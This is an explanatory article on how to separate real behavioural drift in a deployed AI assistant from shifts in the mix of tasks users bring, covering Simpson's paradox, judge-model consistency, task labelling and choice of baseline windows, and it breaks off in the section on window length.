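# Telling behavioural drift in a deployed AI model from a change in its tasks

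## What counts as drift, and how a change in tasks imitates it

Tests before release can't fully cover the work people will bring to an AI assistant, so the company keeps measuring its behaviour after release. It often averages a score over each week's conversations, such as how often the assistant refuses a request, how often its code runs, or how often it agrees with a user who is plainly wrong. When one of these averages moves, the assistant may be acting differently because an engineer changed something or a server developed a fault, or it may be unchanged and people have started to ask it for other things. The average alone does not show which happened, and an engineer who looks for a change to reverse will waste time if only the requests have changed.

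The field has no settled vocabulary for this problem, so some definitions are needed first. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It describes common terminology as still "nascent" and lists detecting drift among the barriers to monitoring.

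### The system, its behaviour and its tasks

Users always interact with a *deployed system*, which consists of the model, its system prompt (the standing instructions that the provider places before every conversation), its tools, its settings and the software that serves it.

A *behaviour measure* is a number that an analyst computes from the system's replies or actions, such as the share of replies that a reviewer flags for unfounded agreement. It has to cover many interactions because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on two tries, so one changed reply is weak evidence of drift.

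The *task mix* is each kind of task's share of interactions in a given period, and a *mix shift* is a change in those shares. *Behavioural drift* is a change in how the deployed system behaves on the same kind of task, whatever the cause. It includes improvements as well as deteriorations.

The words "whatever the cause" include changes that people would not ordinarily call drift. A deliberate upgrade counts if it changes the replies to the same kind of request, and so does an edit to the settings or the system prompt. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that in spring 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding assistant, Claude Code, without changing the model's weights. Anthropic then added an instruction to be less wordy, which turned out to hurt coding quality.

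Faults in the systems that serve a model also count as drift. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced several weeks of intermittently worse replies to three infrastructure bugs. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and a selection step picked poorer responses too often.

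A user who picks the same model name in March and April may therefore be talking to two different systems, so an analyst who compares the two periods cannot rely on the name to hold the system constant.

### One average, two ways to move it

Suppose an analyst has sorted every interaction into exactly one kind of task. The overall rate of flagged replies is then a weighted average of the rates on the separate tasks:

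$$R = \sum_k w_k \, r_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of interactions that falls to task $k$, and $r_k$ is the flagged rate on that task. The shares add up to 1. The equation holds by arithmetic for any set of interactions sorted by task, so $R$ can change only if the shares or the rates change. A change in the shares is a mix shift, and a change in the rates is behavioural drift as long as the tasks inside each category have stayed alike. The shares and the rates can both change in the same week.

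In this invented example, people use an assistant for coding, writing and personal advice, and reviewers flag replies that agree with the user without good reason. Such replies are rare in coding, where a program either runs or fails, and most common in advice, where people describe a quarrel from their own side and ask whether they were right. In an ordinary month, 60% of interactions are coding, 30% are writing and 10% are advice. Reviewers flag 1% of the coding interactions, 3% of the writing and 10% of the advice, which gives an overall rate of 2.5%.

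In the first case the company launches a phone app, and many more people start asking about their private lives. The shares move to 40%, 30% and 30%. The assistant treats each kind of request exactly as before.

In the second case, a large software firm signs up its whole staff, so coding grows to 80% of interactions, while writing falls to 16% and advice to 4%. In the same month, somebody edits the system prompt, and every flagged rate rises by half.

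| Task | Ordinary month (share × rate) | First case: new mix, same behaviour | Second case: new mix, worse behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% × 1% = 0.60% | 40% × 1% = 0.40% | 80% × 1.5% = 1.20% |
| Writing | 30% × 3% = 0.90% | 30% × 3% = 0.90% | 16% × 4.5% = 0.72% |
| Advice | 10% × 10% = 1.00% | 30% × 10% = 3.00% | 4% × 15% = 0.60% |
| Overall | 2.50% | 4.30% | 2.52% |

Reviewers flag 250 replies per 10,000 interactions in the ordinary month, 430 in the first case and 252 in the second. Chance alone would move a count of 250 by about 16 either way, so nobody would notice the extra two. An analyst who watches only the overall rate would raise an alarm in the first case, where the system has not changed, and miss the second, where an edit made it worse at everything.

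The first case still harmed users. They received 180 more bad replies per 10,000, and a company that cares about them may well decide that advice now deserves more attention than it got when it was a tenth of the traffic. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) cites a similar argument about prediction models, that accuracy on a type of case matters more once that type becomes frequent. But the company cannot fix the first case by finding and undoing a change in the system, because no such change caused it.

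### Simpson's paradox

The second case is an example of Simpson's paradox, a pattern statisticians have known for over a century. In this pattern, an association between two variables appears, disappears or reverses when the population is divided into groups. The opening example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) uses figures from Simpson's 1951 paper. Of 40 patients who received a treatment, 20 recovered, and of 12 who did not receive it, 6 recovered. The treatment seems useless, since half of each group recovered. Yet treated patients recovered more often than untreated patients among both men (about 61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%).

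This happens because men recovered more often than women with or without the treatment, and the treated group was mostly women (27 of 40) while the untreated group was mostly men (7 of 12). The treatment raised the chances of recovery for both men and women, but the larger share of women, whose chances were lower to begin with, pulled down the treated group's average.

In the assistant's case, the later month corresponds to being treated, being flagged corresponds to recovering, and the kind of task corresponds to sex. Coding has by far the lowest flagged rate, and in the second case it made up a larger share of tasks in the later month. That month's average therefore gives more weight to the task that was least often flagged to begin with, which almost exactly offsets the rise in the flagged rate on all three tasks. At the old shares, the new rates would have given an average of 3.75%.

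This is a mild form of the paradox, because the overall rate still rose slightly. A slightly larger shift in task shares produces a full reversal. With shares of 82%, 15% and 3% and the same worsened rates, the overall rate falls to about 2.4%, so a dashboard would show an improvement in a month when every task got worse. The first case, in which the total changes although nothing changes within any group, is called Yule's association paradox.

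A mix shift can conceal only so much, because an overall rate always lies between the lowest and highest of the rates that go into it. The assistant's rates ran from 1% to 10% before the edit and from 1.5% to 15% after it. Because those ranges overlap, some choice of task shares can make the two months look alike. If the edit had pushed every rate above 10%, no mix could have hidden it. A plain average therefore shows large failures across all tasks, but it can miss moderate changes in a system whose tasks have very different rates, such as the invented assistant, where advice is flagged ten times as often as coding.

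A change in tasks can mislead an analyst even without a full reversal. When interactions shift from a task with a low rate to one with a high rate, the shift pushes the overall rate up, and an analyst who attributes the whole change to behaviour gets its size wrong even when the direction is right. Full reversals may be rarer, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations that put their probability at no more than about 3%, though it adds that this depends on whether the sampling assumptions fit real data.

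The paradox disappears if each *stratum*, a group of interactions that an analyst compares only with each other, has the same weight in both periods. The change in the overall rate must then lie between the smallest and largest changes in any stratum. This holds for differences and ratios of rates but not for odds ratios, which can mislead even when the mix is constant. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), a study of AI agents whose users revise their request partway through, includes a simple check of this kind. Its plain average gave more weight to task families with more test cases, so the study also reports an average that weights all seven families equally. That average fell from 0.497 on easy cases to 0.433 on medium and 0.385 on hard ones, which ruled out one big family as the source of the trend. Equal weights are only one choice, and working out how much of an observed change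 comes from the mix and how much from behaviour takes more care.

### The names in machine learning

Machine learning has older terms for the same distinction, but people use them inconsistently, which makes them less helpful. Let $X$ be the input that a system receives and $Y$ the outcome of interest. *Covariate shift* means that the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes between two periods while the relation between input and outcome, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. *Concept shift* means that this relation changes. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) uses these definitions, with "dataset shift" as the general term.

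*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey, instead applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, including covariate shift. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) calls a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes "real" concept drift, and a change in inputs alone "virtual" drift. Webb and colleagues called the terminology "non-uniform and inconsistently applied" in 2015, and it still is.

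Let $X$ be the kind of task the assistant is given and $Y$ whether a reviewer flags its reply. A mix shift is covariate shift, a change in $P(X)$, and behavioural drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. Webb and colleagues observe that $P(Y)$ cannot change unless $P(X)$ or $P(Y \mid X)$ does, which restates the share-times-rate equation.

The match with concept shift is only formal, though. In the classical setting, $Y$ is a fact about the world. In an example from Webb and colleagues, a change in tax law changes which taxpayers count as compliant, so a model that learned the old law goes out of date even though nobody has altered it. For an assistant, $Y$ describes the system's own conduct. If $P(Y \mid X)$ changes while the reviewers still judge as they did, the system is the place to look for the cause.

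"Model drift" is an even looser term. In *Evaluation Blindness*, a classification of failures in deployed AI, Bajaj (2026) uses it for three things: a provider's silent update, a change in the inputs that users send, and the decline in quality with very long prompts. The first is behavioural drift and the second is a mix shift. The third could be either, depending on whether users began to write longer prompts or the system began to handle them worse. Bajaj's standard example is developers' reports in March 2023 that GPT-4 had changed how it wrote code and followed instructions, with no announced update. Those reports came from forums and cannot by themselves show that the developers' own requests had stayed the same. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise uses "drift" for changes in prompts, model, retrieval system, tools, user feedback and refusal policy.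 That definition is reasonable for an alarm meant to go off when anything changes, but it is no use for working out what changed.

The definitions also have a weakness. "Kind of task" is a coarse label, so the mix of prompts within a stratum can change while the label stays the same, and this looks like behavioural drift to anyone who compares strata. Suppose four in five advice requests are everyday questions with a flagged rate of 5%, and the fifth comes from somebody in serious distress, with a rate of 30%. The rate on advice is 10%. If the second group grows to two in five, the rate on advice becomes 15%, the same rise that the system-prompt edit caused in the second case, even though the system has not changed.

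### Do real prompts shift enough to matter?

All of this would matter little in practice if people asked assistants for much the same things from month to month. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) presents LENS, the largest test so far of whether they do. LENS is built from WildChat, a collection of about a million real queries to OpenAI models from people who got free access in return for sharing their data. Seegmiller and Preum kept 479,000 English opening prompts with their replies and divided them by time (twelve periods between April 2023 and May 2024), user group (early or late adopters, heavy or light users) and place (nine regions, from California to Tokyo).

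They then built 192 pairings in which a model is trained on one slice and tested on prompts from another, such as an early period and a later one. Training three small open models separately on each of 27 slices produced 81 trained models. In every pairing, the trained model competed with an "oracle", the same base model trained on other data from the slice that supplied the test prompts. GPT-4o, the judge model, picked the better reply or declared a tie. The evaluation covered 57,600 prompts.

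They measured the shift itself mainly with MAUVE, a score that turns texts into vectors and compares how two collections are distributed in the resulting space. A score near 1 means the collections are alike, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

| Slices differ by | MAUVE | Trained model loses to oracle | Wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.96 | – | – | – |
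| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

So prompts shift far more than random sampling would produce. Measures of vocabulary overlap and of how typical a new prompt is of the old collection also showed this. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, barely distinguished real shifts from random splits. Both the shift and the loss rate grew with the gap between the training period and the test period.

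In the study, the trained model lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons. This figure doesn't measure how far quality fell, because a model can lose nearly every comparison by a small margin. The time result is closest to the situation of a deployed assistant, and it was fairly even, at 44% against 37%. This may be partly because a model and its oracle drew on some of the same early months, whereas the user groups and regions had no data in common.

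The size of the shift also predicts the size of the damage poorly. User groups differed least by MAUVE, yet their losses were almost as lopsided as those for regions. One possible explanation is that WildChat's replies came from several OpenAI models, so two slices may have differed in the quality of their training replies as well as in their prompts. Holding the base model, the amount of training data and the training procedure constant, as Seegmiller and Preum did, would not remove such a difference.

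LENS suggests that an average can move even when the model has not changed. Its trained models stayed frozen throughout, but their performance relative to a better-matched model still depended on whose prompts they were given and when. Because its models were small and each was trained on at most 10,000 examples, LENS does not show how far the flagged rate of a large general assistant would move.

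Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of prompts, chosen to show the sharpest contrast between slices. Later prompts tended to be longer and to include explicit formatting instructions, while earlier ones were casual and exploratory. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that users' expectations of the model had changed, not just their topics. Ninety pairs chosen for contrast are weak evidence, but if the pattern is real, a count of tasks would miss it, because a writing request with added formatting rules is still a writing request.

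## Scoring behaviour and sorting interactions by task

To separate changes in behaviour rates from changes in task shares, an analyst needs a behaviour score and a task label for each interaction in both periods. The provider has to store the data needed to produce them as the interactions happen, because it can't be collected later.

### What to log

Each record should hold the request, the messages before it, the reply and any tool calls, along with the time and identifiers for the user and session. The identifiers are needed because forty requests from one person on one afternoon tend to resemble each other, so they are weaker evidence than forty requests from forty people. The record should also list the version of every part of the deployed system that answered, the system's settings and, where possible, the servers involved. The task label and behaviour scores go into the same record,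 with the version of the program or model that produced them.

Providers usually score only a sample of interactions, so they should also record how each one was selected. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for studying private conversations in bulk and uses two sampling methods. The first draws replies at random and keeps the latest one from each conversation, which favours long conversations. The second draws conversations at random, which gives long and short ones equal weight. If coding conversations run longer than others, an analyst who switched methods between March and April would see a shift in the task mix even if the mix had stayed the same.

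The unit of counting can cause the same problem. In its March 2026 report on Claude usage, Anthropic (2026) notes that Claude Code splits a piece of coding work into smaller calls to the model, and that the report's classifier labels each call as a separate task. A new version of Claude Code that divided the work differently would change the task counts even if programmers brought the same projects.

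### Turning replies into numbers

The simplest measures of behaviour are ones a program can compute by counting, such as the length of replies, the share of replies that contain a refusal or the share of generated programs that run. For a system that uses tools, ratios are often more informative. If a coding assistant starts opening fewer files for each file it edits, it may be preparing less carefully, or its users may have started pasting the files into their requests.

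Counts take little effort and are repeatable, but they can't detect unfounded agreement. For that, analysts give a judge model the scoring criteria, a request and its reply, and record the score it returns. How well such scores match human opinion depends heavily on the question. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's labels with those of human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The model's kappa against the most common human answer was 0.83 on whether a message was related to work, but only 0.14 on the quality of the interaction. The annotators barely agreed with each other on quality either (0.20), perhaps partly because they saw the user's messages but not the assistant's replies. A provider that wants to track unfounded agreement should therefore first check whether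 several people, given the same replies, flag the same ones.

### Keeping the judge constant

If the judge changes between two periods, the scores can drift even when the system has not changed. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured the size of this effect by having old and new versions of three open models score the same pool of machine-learning research proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma was slightly stricter on the main pool, but chance could explain the difference. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it wrote a specific rationale for each one.

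Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in the new Mistral's scores but had no effect on the old version. So the exact wording of the judge's prompt, its model version and its settings must all stay constant.

Sometimes the judge has to change anyway, for instance because its provider retires the model. The analyst can then rescore a stored sample from the baseline period with the new judge. Suppose the old judge flagged 10% of the invented assistant's advice replies in March, and a new judge flags 13% of those in April. The analyst runs the new judge over the stored March replies, so that the same judge has scored both months. If it flags 13% of the March replies too, the change of judge explains the whole rise. If it flags 10%, the assistant's replies have changed. This only works if the assistant's provider has kept the text of the March interactions,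 not just the scores.

The stored sample has to cover every kind of task. Mistral's new version was useless at scoring research proposals, but on 48 pieces of code review it could still tell good from bad and had only become more lenient. An adjustment based on coding replies might therefore be wrong for advice.

Converting the old scores with a formula would take less work than rescoring. This works when the new judge scores uniformly higher or lower, but Zhang and Yang found that the best single conversion removed less than 8% of the item-by-item disagreement between versions. They propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on a small set of items before putting it into use. If it gives nearly every item the same score, the provider should not use it. If it ranks the items in a different order from the old judge, the provider should rescore the old material. A conversion is enough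 only if the scores have moved up or down together. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds for these diagnoses after seeing part of their data, but the thresholds then gave the matching diagnosis on two later pairs of models.

A hosted judge can also change without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) guards against this with an anchor set of items that people label before monitoring starts. The current judge rescores one of these items at regular intervals, and the monitor tracks the gap between the judge's score and the human label. Since the items and their labels never change, only a change in the judge can move the gap. The monitor attributes an alarm on live traffic to the judge if the anchor gap has also triggered an alarm, either earlier or within a set number of interactions afterwards. Otherwise it attributes the alarm to the system.

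In Li's tests on real judge changes, this rule identified a switch to another Gemini version in all 60 runs. It also correctly attributed 110 of 120 runs in which a stricter scoring prompt had distorted the main scores. But when the judge and the system change together, the rule returns only "judge", so the system's change stays hidden until someone repairs the scores.

A fixed judge can come to agree less with the intended human standard when the stream of cases changes, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls "judge drift". For example, a judge that scores replies about everyday quarrels well may do badly on replies to people in distress, and a mix shift can bring in more of those. An anchor set can't reveal this, because its items stay the same. To detect it, people have to label some fresh replies from each kind of task from time to time and compare their labels with the judge's.

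### Choosing the categories

Analysts can write their own list of tasks, borrow one from labour statistics, or let a model find groups in the data.

Chatterji and colleagues used a written list of 24 categories, such as translation, computer programming and how-to advice. A model assigns each message to one category, and the categories combine into seven broad topics. A short list is easy to understand and stays the same from month to month, but uses that nobody foresaw end up under "other" or in a category that doesn't quite fit. Labels can be contestable even when the list is short. On the seven topics, the model's kappa against the most common human label was 0.56, and the human annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.47.

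The main occupational list is O*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up each job. Anthropic uses it in the Economic Index, its series of reports on what people do with Claude. In the January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) counted over 3,000 different work tasks in conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer product. Such a list is detailed, and outsiders maintain it, but the detail makes labelling harder. When two people sorted 100 messages into O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities for Chatterji and colleagues, their agreement was low, with a kappa of about 0.35. The list also covers private life poorly. Asking an assistant whether you were right to shout at your brother is not an occupational task, so a provider that wants to monitor personal advice needs other categories as well.

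Clustering starts from the conversations themselves, so it can pick up uses that no list contains. Clio, the main published example, works in these steps:

1. A small Claude model receives each sampled conversation with a question, such as what the user's overall request is, and answers in at most two sentences without names or other identifying details. Tamkin and colleagues call such an attribute a "facet". A program computes simple facets, such as the number of turns, directly.
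2. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, arranged so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then divides the summaries into a preset number of clusters by grouping those that lie near each other.
3. A larger Claude model names and describes each cluster. It receives 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest from outside, so that the name captures what sets the cluster apart.
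4. Claude proposes broader categories, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to a parent and renames the parents to fit what they contain. Repeating this produces a hierarchy that runs from a few dozen broad headings down to thousands of narrow ones.
5. Analysts browse the result as a map or a tree, and can colour it by another facet, such as language.

To protect privacy, Clio keeps private details out of the summaries and discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which concerns the extraction of private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too few. A model then reads the cluster descriptions and removes any that still contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster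 descriptions. The minimum size is a drawback for drift monitoring, since a rare but serious kind of request may never form a cluster large enough to keep.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the sorting on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them under the correct heading out of 20 broad ones, and sorted 84% correctly in a similar test on harmful topics. Real conversations are messier, but human reviewers judged 93% of Clio's summaries accurate in a random sample of 100. The summaries failed mainly on long conversations in which the user had asked for several things.

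Clusters also make comparisons over time harder. Tamkin and colleagues describe conversations as a continuous range of types without natural boundaries, so clustering April's data separately may produce different boundaries from March's. An analyst should cluster both months together, or keep March's clusters and assign each April request to the nearest one.

### How much the task mix moves

Published usage figures show that task shares can change a good deal within a few months.

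| Product | Kind of use | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | Computer and mathematical tasks | 40% (March 2025) | 35% (February 2026) |
| Claude.ai | Coursework | 19% (November 2025) | 12% (February 2026) |
| Claude.ai | Personal use | 35% (November 2025) | 42% (February 2026) |
| ChatGPT | Writing | 36% (July 2024) | 24% (July 2025) |
| ChatGPT | Seeking information | 14% (July 2024) | 24% (July 2025) |
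| ChatGPT | Technical help | 12% (July 2024) | 5% (July 2025) |
| ChatGPT | Images and other media | 2% (July 2024) | 7.8% (mid-2026) |

The figures for Claude.ai come from the January and March reports of the Economic Index. Those for ChatGPT come from Chatterji and colleagues, except for the latest share of images and other media, which is from OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The two sets of figures are not comparable, because Anthropic counts conversations, OpenAI counts messages, and their categories differ. Both also leave out much professional use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which now runs to September 2026, excludes company accounts and the coding product Codex.

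Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter holidays, and part of the rise in personal use to an increase in more casual new users. Coding has also been moving from Claude.ai to tools that call the model directly, so a task can become less common in one product while it grows in another.

The mix of tasks also changes within a week. Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. For the invented assistant, a shift of that size towards advice would change the overall rate every Saturday. Anthropic also found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May.

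### Label the request, never the reply

The analyst must assign task categories using only the request and what preceded it. If the label also depends on the reply being tested, a change in behaviour can move interactions from one category to another, and the analyst will mistake it for a change in the mix of tasks. This is an example of a more general statistical mistake, adjusting for a variable that the treatment affects.

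Suppose the invented assistant handles 10,000 interactions in its ordinary mix of 6,000 coding, 3,000 writing and 1,000 advice. After an update, it starts adding personal advice to some coding answers. For example, when a programmer mentions that a colleague disliked her code, the assistant corrects the code and then assures her that the colleague was being unfair. It adds such advice in 600 of the 6,000 coding interactions, and reviewers flag 60 of those 600 replies for unfounded agreement. They flag the other coding replies at the old rate of 1%, and nothing else changes.

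| Stratum | Before the update | After, labelled from the request | After, labelled from the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 of 6,000 = 1.0% | 114 of 6,000 = 1.9% | 54 of 5,400 = 1.0% |
| Writing | 90 of 3,000 = 3.0% | 90 of 3,000 = 3.0% | 90 of 3,000 = 3.0% |
| Advice | 100 of 1,000 = 10.0% | 100 of 1,000 = 10.0% | 160 of 1,600 = 10.0% |
| Overall | 250 of 10,000 = 2.5% | 304 of 10,000 = 3.0% | 304 of 10,000 = 3.0% |

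If conversations are labelled from the request, the flagged rate on coding has almost doubled, which points to the update as the cause. A labeller that reads whole conversations finds personal advice in those 600 cases and labels them "advice". Every stratum then has exactly its old rate, and the analyst concludes that users have started to ask for more advice, although none have. If reviewers had flagged only 30 of the 600 replies, the rate on advice would have appeared to fall from 10% to about 8%, and the update would have looked like an improvement.

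Chatterji and colleagues followed the rule when labelling topics. Their classifier receives one user message and up to ten messages before it, but not the reply. It needs the earlier messages because a request such as "10 more" can't be understood without them. Only their score for interaction quality also uses later messages, which the rule allows for scores.

Clio, by contrast, gives its summarising model the whole transcript up to the latest turn. The model's instructions include sample summaries that mention the assistant refusing or needing several attempts. This does no harm in a survey of how people use Claude, but if refusals became more common, the summaries could change and move conversations into other clusters. An analyst using Clio's method to study drift should cut each transcript off before the reply under test.

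Some categories depend on the model's behaviour by design. Anthropic's June 2026 report sorts conversations by what Claude produced, such as an explanation, a document or an app. It compares how much Claude decides for itself in Claude Code with how much it decides in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks. About two thirds of the difference comes from greater delegation on the same kinds of output, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. This is a reasonable way to describe two products, but if an update led Claude to write a full report where it used to give a short explanation, the calculation would count that change in behaviour as a change in the mix of outputs.

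The rule still doesn't fully separate the assistant's behaviour from the user's task in long conversations, because "what preceded it" includes the assistant's own earlier replies. If the updated assistant mentions the programmer's colleague in its first answer, the programmer may well ask about the colleague in her second message. That message is a request for advice, but the assistant's answer prompted it. Analysts can check for this by comparing opening requests separately, since no earlier reply in the conversation can have shaped them.

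### How fine the strata should be

Broad strata can hide changes in their mix of requests, as in the earlier example of advice requests from people in serious distress. Splitting advice into everyday and distressed requests would have shown a steady rate for each. However, requests can get harder even under the same narrow label.

Testing narrow strata can also detect drift that testing a broad one misses. Li simulated a drop in quality confined to one topic. A test that pooled all topics never detected the drop, whether the main judge scored 10%, 20% or 30% of the replies, but separate tests for each topic could detect it with the same percentages scored.

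Splitting interactions by task leaves fewer cases in each group. With 1,000 advice interactions and a flagged rate of 10%, an analyst expects 100 flags. Chance typically moves that count by about 9 in either direction, so a rise to 150 is very unlikely to be random. If the analyst divides the same interactions into 50 groups of 20, each group has about two flags, and a rise to three could easily be chance. In one analysis for its January report, Anthropic used only O*NET tasks with at least 100 observations.

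Analysts can compare interactions within each narrow stratum and then average the differences, instead of interpreting each stratum on its own. Anthropic did this with user groups in its March report. Conversations of people who had used Claude for six months or more were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, by Claude's own assessment, than those of newer users. When Anthropic compared the groups only within the same O*NET task and the same cluster of requests, the gap shrank to about 3 points, so part of the raw difference came from the tasks that experienced users chose. Analysts can use the same calculation to compare two months instead of two user groups.

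Strata that are still too small need pooling. OpenAI puts rare work activities into an "Other" group in its public usage data. This is simple, but the contents of such a group can change completely from one month to the next. Merging tasks with similar flagged rates is safer, because a shift between two tasks changes their combined rate by the size of the shift times the difference between their rates. If 20% of the interactions in a merged stratum move from a task with a rate of 9% to one with a rate of 11%, the combined rate rises by 0.4 percentage points. With rates of 5% and 30%, it rises by 5 points. Analysts should choose the merges from baseline data, before they look at the current scores, and apply them to both periods.

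Another option keeps the small stratum but pulls its estimate towards the rate of the broader category it belongs to:

$$\hat r = \frac{n\,r + m\,r_{\text{parent}}}{n + m}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases in the stratum, $r$ is its observed rate, and $m$ is the weight given to the parent's rate, measured in cases. With 4 flags in 20 cases, a parent rate of 10% and $m = 80$, the estimate is 12% instead of 20%. This makes the estimates less noisy, but it also understates real drift in a small stratum until more cases arrive.

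### When the labels are wrong

Even if the labeller makes errors at the same rate in both periods, a change in the mix of tasks can make behaviour within a stratum appear to change. Suppose the labeller marks 5% of coding requests as advice and 5% of advice requests as coding, and labels every writing request correctly. In the ordinary month, the "advice" stratum then holds 950 real advice requests with 95 flags and 300 coding requests with 3 flags, a rate of 7.8%. When the phone app launches, the mix moves to 4,000 coding and 3,000 advice requests, while the assistant behaves exactly as before. The "advice" stratum now holds 2,850 real advice requests with 285 flags and 200 coding requests with 2 flags, a rate of 9.4%. The rate on "coding" also rises, from about 1.1% to 1.3%, so both strata appear to get worse.

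If people check a sample and find out how often the labeller confuses the two tasks, the analyst can undo the damage. In the ordinary month the labeller reports 1,250 advice and 5,750 coding requests. Writing $A$ and $C$ for the true numbers gives two equations:

$$0.95A + 0.05C = 1{,}250, \qquad 0.05A + 0.95C = 5{,}750$$

Their solution is $A = 1{,}000$ and $C = 6{,}000$. Applying the same equations to the flags (98 and 62) gives 100 and 60, which restores the true rates of 10% and 1%. The correction assumes that the labeller errs equally often on flagged and unflagged interactions, and its accuracy is limited by that of the human check behind it. Chatterji and colleagues checked their topic labels on 149 messages, too few to estimate precisely how often the labeller confuses each pair of topics. Real errors are also lopsided. Their model assigned too many messages to practical guidance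 and too few to technical help.

The labeller needs the same care as the judge. If its model or prompt changes, the analyst should relabel the stored baseline requests with the new version.

### New and retired categories

Some kinds of task appear in only one of the two periods. The share of images and other media in ChatGPT jumped in April 2025, when new image features came out. If a product had no such feature in its baseline month, there is no old rate to compare, so the condition of overlap fails. Filing the new requests under the nearest old category would change what that category contains. The analyst should give them their own stratum, leave it out of the comparison and state its share of current traffic. A task that disappears should also be left out, and the analyst should state its share of baseline traffic.

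If the list of task categories changes but the tasks don't, the analyst can relabel both periods with the new list. Smaller revisions are easier if the log keeps the most detailed label available. For example, the analyst can regroup OpenAI's 24 categories into different broad topics without running the classifier again.

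## Choosing the baseline window

Once every interaction has a score and a task label, the analyst has to choose an earlier period to compare with this week. That choice determines which kinds of drift the comparison can reveal. For example, a system that gets slightly worse every week can look normal compared with last month, even if it is much worse by the end of the year than it was at the start.

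### How the comparison works

A monitoring program compares records from a past period, the *baseline*, with records from a recent one, the *current window*. It computes the same statistic on both, such as the flagged rate on writing tasks, and raises an alarm if the current figure exceeds the baseline's by more than a threshold. A week later it moves the current window forward and repeats the calculation. A *rolling baseline* moves forward too, while a *fixed baseline* stays where the analyst set it.

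Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring*, the guide to a commercial monitoring product, gives the example of a monitor that runs on 31 January and compares the latest seven days with the 24 days before them, from 1 to 24 January. The guide warns against overlapping windows. Records in both would make the periods look more alike than they are.

The program should make this comparison for each stratum as well as for all interactions together. In the earlier example, growth in coding hid the effect of a system-prompt edit in the overall comparison, but separate baselines for the three tasks would have shown the rise in each.

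Two recent monitors work this way. Li estimates a normal score for every combination of scoring criterion and topic before monitoring starts. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at the US retailer Target. A judge model scores product recommendations every four hours, and the monitor keeps a separate history for each recommendation strategy because scores differ between strategies even on an ordinary day. In one run, the judge gave low scores to 13% of suggested substitutes and 38.5% of suggested bundles. With one shared baseline, a shift from substitutes to bundles would have looked like a decline in quality.

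### Four kinds of baseline

A fixed baseline, such as the first four weeks after release, shows the total change since then, even if the change was gradual. It becomes less representative over time as users bring new kinds of task and the requests within each existing stratum change. The analyst should choose the baseline weeks before seeing later scores, because almost any month looks bad compared with the best month of the past year.

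Fiddler, a company that sells monitoring software, recommends for most uses a fixed baseline built from data from before deployment. For an assistant, that would mean comparing real users' requests with test prompts, which differ from them in task mix and difficulty. The first weeks of real use are a safer baseline.

A rolling baseline, such as the previous four weeks, works well for detecting sudden changes in behaviour, because the tasks and users have had little time to change between the baseline and the current window.

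An *expanding* baseline contains everything from a starting date up to the current window. It becomes less noisy as it grows, but it also comes to average over many versions of the system and responds more slowly to change. If scores hold steady for a year and then jump to a new level, they must stay there for another year before the baseline has moved halfway to it.

A *seasonally matched* baseline compares a period with the same part of earlier weeks or years, such as this Saturday with earlier Saturdays or this April with last April. This helps avoid mistaking regular changes in the task mix, such as the weekend rise in personal use of Claude, for drift. The simplest precaution is to make every window a whole number of weeks, so that each has the same share of Saturdays. Matching whole seasons takes at least a year of records, and by then the provider may have replaced the model.

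### How long the windows should be

Longer windows reduce noise, but the benefit depends on which window grows. For a rate $r$ and independent interactions, the typical chance difference between the windows is

$$\sqrt{r(1-r)\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{current}}}+\frac{1}{n_{\text{baseline}}}\right)}$$

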